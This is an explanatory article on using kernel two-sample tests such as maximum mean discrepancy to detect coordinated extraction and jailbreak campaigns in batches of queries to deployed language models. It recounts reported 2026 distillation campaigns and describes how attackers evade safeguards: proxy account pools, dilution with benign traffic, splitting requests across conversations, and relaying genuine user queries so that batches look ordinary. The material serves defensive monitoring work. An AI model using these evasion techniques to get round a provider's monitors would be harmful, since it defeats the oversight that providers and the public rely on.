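# Two-sample tests for detecting coordinated query campaigns against deployed language models

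## What is a coordinated query campaign, and why examine queries in batches?

A coordinated query campaign is a set of many queries that one actor, or a group working together, sends to a language model for a single hostile purpose, often through many accounts. Any one of these queries may look harmless, but together they may still differ from what ordinary users send. A company that runs a language model can look for this difference with a two-sample test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. It compares the queries arriving now with a stored sample of ordinary queries.

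People use a commercial language model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get text back. Both require an account, and both send queries to the servers of the company (the provider), where the model answers them. The provider does not share the model itself, so people can use it only by sending queries. The provider can log those queries, limit how many an account may send, and close accounts that break its terms.

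Providers already screen this traffic, usually with single-query classifiers, which score one prompt, answer or conversation at a time for signs of misuse. If the score passes a threshold, the provider's system blocks or flags the request.

Campaigns differ in what the attacker wants. Some attackers want a forbidden answer and use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the model's training or the provider's filters. If the first wording fails, the attacker can try hundreds more. Other attackers probe the safeguards, sending queries to learn which ones get through. Persistent attackers do this continuously, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In extraction, the attacker copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. AI companies routinely use this technique,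 called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but it is objectionable when done to someone else's model without permission.

The same people may do all of these at once. An April 2026 White House memo, which ASIS International quoted, described extraction campaigns that used jailbreaks to expose proprietary information.

### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Extraction is the best-documented kind of campaign, because several American companies and agencies published accounts of it in 2026. Anthropic published the first detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, in February 2026. The company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot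 and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. By comparison, The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reported over 100,000 requests in a single campaign against Google's Gemini.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the accused developers got around this by using proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts and open a new account whenever the provider closes one. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with unrelated requests from other customers. Anthropic believed the mixing was meant to hide the extraction.

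In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned the public about extraction from American developers in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI alongside the three companies from February, and said they had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments in which these models read and write) since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the operators spread their requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single point of detection would catch them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports, from the same advisory, that they also used pools of premium accounts to stay under usage limits. Each provider therefore sees only part of the campaign, and even that part is split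 across accounts.

Anthropic's September report gave much higher numbers. According to a summary by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), the largest case was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly three million in a day. Every request in that campaign carried the same instruction, which made Claude write out its internal reasoning. Moonshot instead passed questions from its own chatbot's customers to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as its own, sending nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days.

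OpenAI published the last disclosure, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. The operators wanted the model's working notes, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning and withholds from the final answer. They started at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern. Further investigation found related prompts from more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI had shut the operation down by 28 July. The company's post said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

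Dividing queries by accounts gives a rough idea of how visible each campaign was from inside a single account.

| Campaign | Accounts | Queries | Mean per account | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on Claude, disclosed February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 | Anthropic |
| Z.AI on Claude, June and July 2026 | 273 | over 3.4 million | about 12,500 | unwire.hk |
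| Moonshot's relayed customers on Claude, ten days | 5,380 | nearly 300,000 | about 56 | unwire.hk |
| Spike on OpenAI's models, 24–25 July 2026 | over 4,000 | 16,000 | about 4 | Tom's Hardware |

A provider hardly needs statistics to spot an account that sends 12,500 queries within weeks, because its volume stands out, but an account that sends four queries in two days looks like a casual user's.

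The accusing companies supplied all of these figures and names. In a February post, Anthropic said it based its attributions on matching IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. It did not publish the records that outsiders would need to check them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it could not tell whether all the operators belonged to a single actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company cited no technical evidence for the attribution; OpenAI told him it would share nothing further "for security reasons".

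The accused companies have said little. None of the three had answered the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July, after US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, Moonshot denied building it by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence. The Chinese government has said more than the companies. Its embassy in Washington and its Foreign Ministry both rejected the September advisory, and the ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to a CNN story carried by WHDH, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. CNN had asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment when it published the story.

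The providers' disclosures are useful for detection because they describe what such traffic looks like. Providers hold the logs, so they are more reliable on this than on motive or nationality. Detection does not require knowing who was behind the traffic, which a test that looks only at queries could not determine anyway.

### What a single-query classifier misses

Anthropic published an example of the prompts it repeatedly saw in extraction traffic. The prompt casts the model as an expert data analyst and asks for insights grounded in real data, with transparent reasoning. An office worker could plausibly send the same prompt, so a classifier should not block it. Anthropic became suspicious because variations on the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. This repetition was the evidence of misuse, and a safeguard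 that scores one query at a time cannot detect it.

Attackers can also split up a request that would look alarming as a whole. According to unwire.hk's account of Anthropic's September report, a unit in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance and flight-control code for rockets and missiles. The unit spread the work over separate conversations so that no single prompt exposed the plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the requests but not others.

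Jailbreak attempts differ somewhat in that a good classifier will recognise most of them. But if each attempt gets through with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A thousand attempts would therefore have about a 63% chance of beating a classifier that stops 99.9% of them. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps rewording an idea that the classifier reliably blocks will do worse. In either case, a classifier that judges each query separately ignores the most telling fact about the successful query, which is that hundreds of failed ones came before it. Counting failures per account helps only until the attacker splits the thousand attempts among 250 accounts, with four each.

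According to the abstract of *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Davies and colleagues (2026) showed that automated black-box jailbreaks evaded even the strongest single-query defences, and called for batch-level monitoring to supplement them. Black-box jailbreaks work from the model's responses, without access to its internals.

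A provider could write a rule for each pattern it discovers, and a rule would probably catch something as crude as Alibaba's fixed instruction. But rules quickly become outdated as campaigns change. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Z.AI first targeted the cyberattack abilities of one Claude model, then moved to another when Anthropic strengthened the protections. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but it does not explain the statistics behind them in its February post.

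### What a batch can reveal

A group of queries can provide evidence of a campaign that the individual queries don't. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten ordinary queries asks for step-by-step reasoning about a set of data. Among 1,000 ordinary queries, about 100 should be of this type, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so any count from 80 to 120 is unremarkable. If a campaign supplies 50 of the 1,000 queries, all of this type, the expected count rises to 145, nearly five standard deviations above normal. That gives the provider good reason to think something is going on, but not to block any particular query, because about 95 of the 145 come from ordinary users.

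The thousand queries that the provider tests together are the *window*, or batch. The figure of one in ten comes from the *reference*, a stored sample of past queries that the provider assumes are benign. The *attacker fraction*, written ρ, is the share of the window's queries that belong to a campaign, here 5%. Anthropic's February post gives counts of exchanges but not Claude's total traffic over the same period, so outsiders cannot calculate ρ from it.

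In the example, somebody had to know in advance which type of query to count. A two-sample test can work without that knowledge because it compares the window as a whole with the reference as a whole. It usually compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent queries, computed so that queries with similar content get similar lists. Each query can be pictured as a point in space, with requests for recipes in one region and requests for tax advice in another. The test then measures how far the window's points, taken together, differ from the reference's.

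Two rates describe how well such a test works. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of purely benign windows that the test flags. The *detection rate*, which statisticians call power, is the share it flags among windows that contain attack queries. Neither rate means much alone, because a test that flagged every window would have a perfect detection rate but also a 100% false-alarm rate.

The test is weaker when attackers send a smaller share of the queries. In the invented example, if the attacker fraction ρ falls from 5% to 1%, the expected count in a window of 1,000 is 109, and chance alone often produces a count that high. A window of 10,000 would make the same 1% detectable, at about three standard deviations, but the provider would have to collect ten times as many queries before running the test. A proxy network lowers ρ when it mixes extraction queries with unrelated requests. Moonshot's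 relayed traffic may be even harder to detect, because the queries came from ordinary people with ordinary questions, and their content might differ from the reference in little more than language and topic.

Comparing against the reference can also fail. If ordinary users begin to ask for data analysis more often, say in one query in seven at the end of a financial quarter, the expected count reaches 143 without any attack. And if the campaign was already running at the same rate when the provider stored its reference, the provider will expect 145 and the attack will look like normal traffic.

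The usefulness of batch testing therefore depends on whether a test can flag a campaign that is small or hidden among a much larger number of ordinary queries. It also depends on whether the test still works when the reference sample is out of date or contains the attacker's own queries.

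## How does a kernel two-sample test decide that a batch looks different?

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that the queries in the window and those in the reference come from the same distribution. The provider calculates a test statistic, a number that grows as the two samples become less alike, and works out how large it could plausibly get by chance if the null hypothesis were true. If the statistic exceeds that limit, the provider rejects the null hypothesis and flags the window.

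The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) sets out its theory and several tests based on it.

### How MMD measures a difference

MMD depends on a *kernel*, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that scores how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²), where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between the embeddings. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* σ controls how quickly it falls.

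For a query *X* drawn from a distribution *P*, the average similarity *k*(*X*, *t*) to a point *t* in the embedding space is high if *P* puts many queries near *t*. Computing this average for every *t* gives a function, μ_*P*(*t*) = E[*k*(*X*, *t*)], which resembles a blurred map of where the queries lie. This function is called the *mean embedding* of *P*. It represents the whole distribution, whereas the embeddings discussed so far each represent a single query.

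MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings. Equivalently, it is the largest difference in a function's average value between the two distributions, taken over a certain family of smooth functions, which is why it is called the maximum mean discrepancy. The function that reaches this maximum, which Gretton and colleagues call the witness function, is proportional to μ_*P* − μ_*Q*, the difference between the two embeddings. Its peaks and troughs show where one distribution has more queries than the other.

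The square of the distance multiplies out in the same way as (*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*:

MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*X*, *X*′)] + E[*k*(*Y*, *Y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*X*, *Y*)]

Here *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from *P*, and *Y* and *Y*′ are independent draws from *Q*. A provider has only samples, so it replaces each expectation with an average. For *m* reference embeddings *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ and *n* window embeddings *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, the unbiased estimator is

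[1/(*m*(*m* − 1))] Σ_{*i*≠*j*} *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + [1/(*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ_{*i*≠*j*} *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − [2/(*mn*)] Σ_{*i*,*j*} *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between two different reference queries. The second is the same average for the window. The third is twice the average similarity between a reference query and a window query. If both samples come from one distribution, queries should be about as similar across samples as within them, and the terms roughly cancel. If the window contains thousands of variations on one extraction prompt, they resemble each other far more than they resemble the reference queries, so the second term rises without a matching rise in the third.

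The first two sums leave out each query's similarity to itself, which is always 1 with a Gaussian kernel and would inflate both averages. Leaving these terms out makes the estimator unbiased, so over many samples it averages out to the true squared MMD. It also allows a single estimate to be negative, even though the true squared MMD is never below zero.

### A worked example, and the permutation test

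Suppose each embedding is a single number, the reference is {0, 1}, the window is {3, 4}, and σ = 1, so the kernel is exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2). Two points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.607. Each sample contains one such pair, so the first two terms are both 0.607. The four pairs with one point from each sample have similarities of 0.011, 0.0003, 0.135 and 0.011, which average 0.039. The estimate is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.039, or about 1.13.

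The estimate of 1.13 looks large, since with this kernel it can never exceed 2. The provider can use a *permutation test* to find out how often chance alone would produce such a value. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "reference" and "window" are arbitrary, and any other division of the same four points was equally likely. So the provider pools the points, divides them in every possible way, and recalculates the statistic each time.

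| Division of the four points | Similarity within the first pair | Similarity within the second pair | Average similarity between pairs | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} (observed) | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.039 | 1.13 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 4} | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.337 | −0.65 |
| {0, 4} and {1, 3} | 0.0003 | 0.135 | 0.309 | −0.48 |

The observed division gives the largest value. There are six ways to choose the two reference points, but swapping the samples leaves MMD unchanged, so each row of the table represents two of them. The *p-value* is the share of divisions whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one, here 2/6, or 1/3. Analysts usually reject the null hypothesis only if the p-value is at or below a level α fixed in advance, often 0.05.

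The test therefore cannot reject here, even though the two samples do not overlap. With only four points, a random division would separate them this cleanly one time in three. With three points in each sample, there are 20 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With four in each, there are 70, and the smallest is 2/70, or about 0.03. Four per sample is therefore the smallest equal size at which a perfect separation can be significant at 0.05.

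Realistic samples can be divided in far too many ways to try them all, so the provider draws *R* divisions at random. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting manipulated images, gives the p-value as (1 + *b*)/(*R* + 1), where *b* is the number of random divisions whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The 1 added to each count is for the observed division itself. This correction keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α for any *R*, though with *R* below 19 the p-value can never be as low as 0.05.

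Changing the labels does not change the kernel values, so the provider computes them once and repeats only the averaging. Even so, with 1,500 queries in each sample, there are about 4.5 million pairs, and doubling both samples quadruples that number.

Some tests avoid the reshuffling. Gretton and colleagues derived thresholds from general inequalities that hold for every distribution, but these thresholds are so high that the test misses many real differences. For a kernel no larger than 1 and two samples of 1,500, one of these formulas sets the threshold for squared MMD at about 0.18. On four sets of brain recordings and gene-activity data, the test with that threshold never found the real differences, while a version that resampled the data missed at most 3.3% of them. The later paper *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a test that runs hundreds of times faster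 than the permutation version and loses only about a factor of √2 in power.

The permutation guarantee assumes that data points are independent, which may not hold for query traffic because follow-up questions in one conversation depend on each other. A benign window with a few long conversations will contain clusters of similar queries. Shuffling breaks up those clusters, so the observed statistic can exceed most of the shuffled ones even without an attack.

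*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem with adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In one case, an attack made four altered versions of each picture, and the test's false-alarm rate rose above the intended 5%. The paper corrects this with a *wild bootstrap*, which multiplies the observations by random numbers that are correlated from one observation to the next, so that the simulated null distribution accounts for dependence. A provider can also set its threshold using past windows of benign traffic instead of shuffling.

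### What the kernel lets the test detect

With some kernels, two different distributions can have the same mean embedding, which makes their MMD zero. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, cannot distinguish two distributions that share a mean and a variance but differ in shape. With a *characteristic* kernel, such as a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero if and only if the distributions are identical.

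This guarantee applies only to embeddings, so if the embedding model places a hostile query and a harmless one at the same point, no kernel can separate them. It also applies to complete distributions, which nobody observes. Gretton and colleagues show that at a fixed sample size no two-sample test can be sure of catching every difference. To apply their construction to query traffic, suppose an attacker collects a million genuine user queries and sends 1,000 of them chosen at random, with repeats allowed. In about 61% of cases no query repeats, and the window is then statistically identical to 1,000 ordinary queries. Moonshot's relayed traffic came fairly close to this.

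Bandwidth matters more in practice, because it sets the scale of difference the test responds to. In the four-point example, σ = 0.1 makes even neighbouring points count as completely dissimilar, and the estimate falls almost to zero. With σ = 100, all the points count as nearly identical, and the estimate is about 0.0009. Neither change alters the p-value, because the values for the other two divisions shrink as well. With real queries, however, bandwidth affects which campaigns the test detects. A very narrow kernel responds only to near-duplicates, so it might catch a campaign that repeats a fixed instruction but would treat two paraphrases as completely unrelated. A very wide kernel reduces MMD to little more than the distance between the two samples' average embeddings, so the test could miss a campaign whose queries lie on either side of the benign average and cancel out.

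The standard compromise, the *median heuristic*, sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. Researchers disagree about how well it works. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a finding that power with a Gaussian kernel does not depend on the bandwidth once it exceeds the median distance. But Gao and colleagues found that tests with an untuned Gaussian kernel performed much worse on adversarial images than tests with a tuned one. A likely reason is that the median reflects the main variation in the data, and the two samples may differ on another scale. In query traffic, the median distance mostly measures how far apart ordinary topics are, while a campaign may be a tight cluster within one topic.

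In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied MMD to extraction queries embedded with a general-purpose sentence-embedding model. To hedge against a bad choice of bandwidth, they averaged four Gaussian kernels with bandwidths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the median. The average can respond to differences at several scales, but if only one kernel detects the campaign, the other three dilute its signal.

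### Variants of the test

**Learned kernels.** A Gaussian kernel treats distance the same way everywhere, so it is poorly suited to distributions that differ in different ways in different regions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* with two distributions of nine clusters each. The cluster centres are the same in both, but the clusters are all round in one distribution, while each has its own stretched shape in the other. No single bandwidth suits all nine. They therefore pass the data through a neural network and apply a simple kernel to its output. They train the network to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises power when samples are large. Maximising MMD² alone would not work, because multiplying the kernel by ten raises MMD² without improving the test. In their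 experiments on synthetic data, particle physics data and images, the learned kernels detected differences more reliably than simple ones.

The main drawback of training a kernel is that it leaves less data for the test. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) explains that the data used to choose the kernel cannot also be used for the final test. Otherwise the kernel would pick up chance differences between the two samples, and the test would treat them as real. A provider that trains the kernel on half of a 1,500-query window has 750 queries left to test. It could instead train the kernel beforehand on known attacks and test the whole window, but the kernel would then suit old campaigns better than new ones.

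Sentence embeddings provide some of the same benefit without this training. Gao and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that MMD with a plain Gaussian kernel failed to detect adversarial images, then detected them by applying a kernel to features from a trained image classifier. An embedding model supplies comparable features for text, but it was trained for other purposes, and Liu, Xu and colleagues caution that features learned for another task help only if they capture the difference in question. For example, an embedding model that groups queries by topic may discard the phrasing that reveals an extraction template.

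**Combinations of kernels.** A provider that does not know the right bandwidth can run the test with several. Running five independent tests at the 5% level and flagging the window whenever any of them rejects would give a false-alarm rate of about 23%. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes MMDAgg, which also rejects if any single-kernel test does, but uses a stricter cut-off chosen to keep the overall rate at α. MMD-FUSE combines the results from all the kernels into a single statistic, close to their maximum, and tests that once.

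Neither method needs to set data aside for training, which is a considerable advantage when windows are small. But the provider has to compute several kernels instead of one, and the threshold is stricter than it would be for an ideal kernel used alone. If none of the kernels captures the difference, combining them will not help much.

*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) applies the same idea of combining scales to a different statistic. It defines a random process that gradually moves points from one sample to the other, adding noise on the way. If the two distributions are the same, the process looks the same forwards and backwards, so the test compares an early stage with its mirror image near the end. The method requires no training and keeps the permutation test's exact false-alarm guarantee. The paper reports that the method matched or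 outperformed leading kernel tests, but the paper appeared only this October, so other groups have had little time to check this result.

In a classifier two-sample test, the analyst trains a classifier on part of the data to tell reference queries from window queries, then measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess. With 750 held-out queries from each sample, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so accuracy above roughly 52.1% is significant at the 5% level. The classifier's only labels are "reference" and "window", so it needs no examples of misuse, unlike the single-query classifiers that providers already run.

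The classifier's accuracy may be only slightly above chance even when the test works. If a campaign supplies 5% of the queries in the window and the other 95% are indistinguishable from the reference, the best possible classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time.

The classifier test is easy to explain and can use any classifier, but it also needs data for training. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that it is almost a special case of MMD, because with a suitable kernel, MMD equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and one half. That kernel uses only the classifier's yes-or-no answers and ignores how confident they are. Comparing average scores instead of accuracy recovers some of the lost information. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that learned kernels did better still. Training a kernel fixes only the features, so the held-out data can still determine how the samples differ,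 whereas a classifier's dividing rule is already fixed after training.

**Statistics that compare spread.** MMD with a characteristic kernel responds to differences in spread, but in small samples it is more sensitive to shifts in the mean embedding. Zhou and colleagues found that batches of adversarial images often had much the same MMD values as batches of clean ones, although their variances were clearly different. They proposed the *variance discrepancy*, which is the squared difference between the spreads of the two samples. The spread of a sample is the average similarity of a point to itself minus the average similarity between two different points. With a Gaussian kernel, the variance discrepancy equals the squared difference between the first two terms of the MMD estimator, without the term that compares one sample with the other.

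This makes the statistic efficient, since it requires only one estimate per sample, but it can miss obvious differences. In the four-point example, both samples have a spread of 1 − 0.607 = 0.393, so the variance discrepancy is zero even though the samples lie far apart. The statistic might work well for a campaign built on one template, which should make a window less spread out than usual. But the evidence for the statistic comes from images, whose spread changes for reasons specific to image classifiers.

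*A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels* (Song and Chen, 2021) uses two statistics. A weighted sum of the two within-sample averages responds mainly to shifts in location, and a weighted difference responds mainly to changes in spread. The test rejects the null hypothesis if twice the smaller p-value is below α. To save time, it splits the data into blocks and compares points only within a block. With 10,000 simulated points in each sample, it took 0.27 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for an earlier block-based MMD test.

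### What a rejection means

A rejection means that the window differs from the reference by more than chance would readily explain, but it doesn't establish that anyone is attacking the model. Gretton and colleagues, for example, suggested using the test to check whether gene-activity data from two laboratories could safely be merged. A rejection there might only mean that the laboratories had worked differently.

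Besides seasonal changes, such as the end-of-quarter rise in data analysis, a single new customer can make a batch look different. A business might connect an application that sends thousands of requests from one template, and its queries would form a tight cluster much like an extraction campaign's. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about images. Their test checks whether two distributions are equal, so harmless changes can trigger it too. In one experiment, their statistics clearly separated batches with a harmless change from adversarial ones. But a provider can use such a separation only if it already knows what each kind of change looks like, and the test does not provide that information.

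A p-value of 0.01 means that, if the null hypothesis holds, about one benign window in a hundred would give a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The probability that the window contains an attack also depends on how common attacks are, so a p-value of 0.01 does not make an attack 99% likely. When the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, the window may still contain an attack, as the four-point example shows.

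Large windows create the opposite problem. When the null hypothesis is true, the chance variation in estimated squared MMD is inversely proportional to the sample size, so with enough data the test will detect even a tiny real difference. Traffic on a Tuesday afternoon never has exactly the same distribution as last month's reference, so the null hypothesis is almost always false, and a large enough window will lead to a rejection on an ordinary day.

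## How is the test set up on live traffic, and how many false alarms follow?

To run the test on live traffic, a provider has to decide which queries go into a window, how to turn each one into numbers, which past queries to compare them with, and how large a difference should raise an alarm. Liu, Guo and Dong give a complete procedure for extraction queries, and most of the measured figures below come from their experiments. They ran the experiments offline on public datasets, so nobody has yet confirmed the figures on a provider's own logs.

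### Which queries go into a window

A window can hold queries from one account, a group of accounts, or everyone who used the service during a short interval. Liu and colleagues mostly used windows of 1,500 queries.

A window of queries from a single account is the easiest to judge, because an extraction account may send almost nothing except attack queries. But the account has to send enough queries to fill the window. On average, each of Z.AI's accounts would have filled eight windows, while each account in Anthropic's February disclosure would have filled less than half of one. Accounts in the July spike on OpenAI's models averaged only about four queries each.

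Pooling accounts avoids this problem. Together, the accounts in the July spike sent 16,000 requests, enough for ten full windows. But to pool them, the provider must already suspect they are linked, perhaps because they share IP addresses or payment details, and proxy services exist partly to hide such links.

Testing all traffic together requires no grouping, but it dilutes the campaign's queries. Suppose a provider receives ten million queries a day, an invented figure used throughout the rest of this section. The July spike was about 8,000 requests a day, which would be 0.08% of that traffic, or roughly one query in each window of 1,500.

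Single-account windows also need their own threshold. A translation agency sends queries for a narrow range of tasks, so 1,500 of them will differ from the provider's overall traffic even if they are all innocent. The provider should therefore base the threshold on how much ordinary accounts differ from the reference. The experiments by Liu and colleagues give little guidance on this, because their "normal user" was a random sample from a dataset, such as medical questions that many people had asked a chatbot.

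The provider also has to decide how often to test. It can test each time a queue of new queries fills, or use a sliding window that keeps most of the previous queries and adds the latest, as Zhou and colleagues describe for images. A sliding window reacts sooner but requires more tests. Its false alarms tend to come in runs, because neighbouring windows share most of their queries.

### What represents a query

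Liu and colleagues tried five sentence-embedding models, and the false-alarm rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%. The choice of model had more effect on how well the test detected heavily diluted campaigns.

The provider could instead use the model's own *hidden states*, the numbers it computes in its inner layers as it reads a prompt. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies a two-sample test to hidden states from batches of jailbreaks diluted with benign prompts. According to its abstract, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests on a set of jailbreaks for Meta's Llama 3. It also identified the features that revealed the attacks, and these features separated jailbreaks that wrap a request in an elaborate scenario from those that ask directly. The abstract gives no false-alarm rate.

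Hidden states may capture more of what matters for safety than a general-purpose embedding does, and the model computes them anyway. But the provider has to store them, and would need to recompute the stored reference for each new version of the model because its hidden states would differ.

Older work on images also favours features from a model trained on a related task. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of compressing images before testing whether their distribution had changed, and found that the outputs of a trained image classifier worked best overall. They acknowledged that compression can hide some changes, but thought such changes unlikely to arise by accident. They did not offer the method as a defence against deliberate attacks.

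### How to set the threshold

Liu and colleagues first divide the benign queries at random, putting 80% into a reference pool and holding back 20% to measure false alarms. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw two batches of 1,500 queries from the reference pool and calculate the squared MMD between them. Repeat this 1,000 times. The results form the null distribution.
2. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these 1,000 values.
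3. When a new window arrives, draw 20 batches from the reference pool, calculate the squared MMD between the window and each batch, and average the 20 results.
4. Flag the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

The procedure needs no examples of attacks. It also takes less computing time than a permutation test, because the provider sets the threshold once instead of reshuffling the queries for every window. Scoring a window against 20 batches took about 0.3 seconds in the experiments. Ten million queries a day make about 6,667 windows of 1,500, and scoring them all would take about 35 minutes at that speed.

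The test flagged six of 2,100 benign windows, or 0.3%. One might expect about 5%, because the threshold was set so that 5% of the calibration values lie above it.

The likely cause (an inference) is that step 3 uses an average and step 1 does not. When the window and a reference batch are both benign, their squared MMD varies by chance. About a quarter of its variance comes from which queries are in the window, a quarter from which are in the reference batch, and half from the interaction between the two samples. Averaging over *L* independent reference batches leaves the window's quarter unchanged and divides the rest by *L*, so the averaged score has about 1/4 + 3/(4*L*) of the variance for a single pair.

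With 20 batches, the averaged score has about 29% of the variance of a single pair's score, or 54% of its standard deviation. If the values followed a bell curve, the 95th percentile for single pairs would be 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. The same threshold would be 3.07 standard deviations above the mean for the averaged score, which would exceed it by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

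Liu and colleagues also varied the number of reference batches, which makes it possible to check this explanation.

| Reference batches averaged | False-alarm rate predicted by this calculation | False-alarm rate measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

With one reference batch, the window's score is calculated the same way as the calibration values, and the false-alarm rate is close to 5%. The rate drops sharply when the score is averaged over several reference batches. The measured rates fall less smoothly than predicted, but each appears to come from only 700 windows, so 0.3% is two false alarms and 1.1% is eight. Squared MMD also has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, which would push the real rates above the predictions.

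A provider therefore cannot predict the false-alarm rate from the percentile. To aim for a particular rate, it should score past benign windows exactly as it scores new ones and set the threshold from those scores. It might then find that it can safely lower the threshold, which would let the test detect more campaigns. On five of the datasets, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised the false-alarm rate from 0% to 1.6%.

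The 0.3% figure is also uncertain. Six false alarms in 2,100 windows are compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 0.6%. Some benign windows were probably counted twice, because several of the 14 experiments used the same benign dataset and had identical false-alarm rates. Liu and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the held-out queries came from the same distribution as the reference, whereas live traffic arrives later and may differ from it.

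An uncalibrated threshold can produce many more false alarms. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (2026), Punjabi tested five single-query classifiers from five vendors, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. The prompts came from collections designed to look dangerous, so the rates on everyday traffic should be lower, but the range shows that a default threshold doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate.

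Punjabi then recalibrated each threshold using harmless paraphrases, which reduced false positives to between 11% and 23%. Jailbreak detection also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers now detected only 10–14% of jailbreaks, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless prompts. Much of their apparent detection had come from thresholds that rejected nearly anything that looked suspicious.

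### When queries depend on each other

The permutation test assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every division of the pooled queries into two samples is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Related queries from one conversation violate this assumption.

In an extreme case, a benign window might consist of 150 conversations, each with ten nearly identical queries. That window contains 6,750 pairs of near-copies, which shuffling would scatter across both samples, so the test rejects. A campaign that supplies 5% of the window by sending one prompt 75 times creates only 2,775 such pairs, so the ordinary conversations would stand out more than the attack. The effect would be smaller in practice because real follow-up questions vary more.

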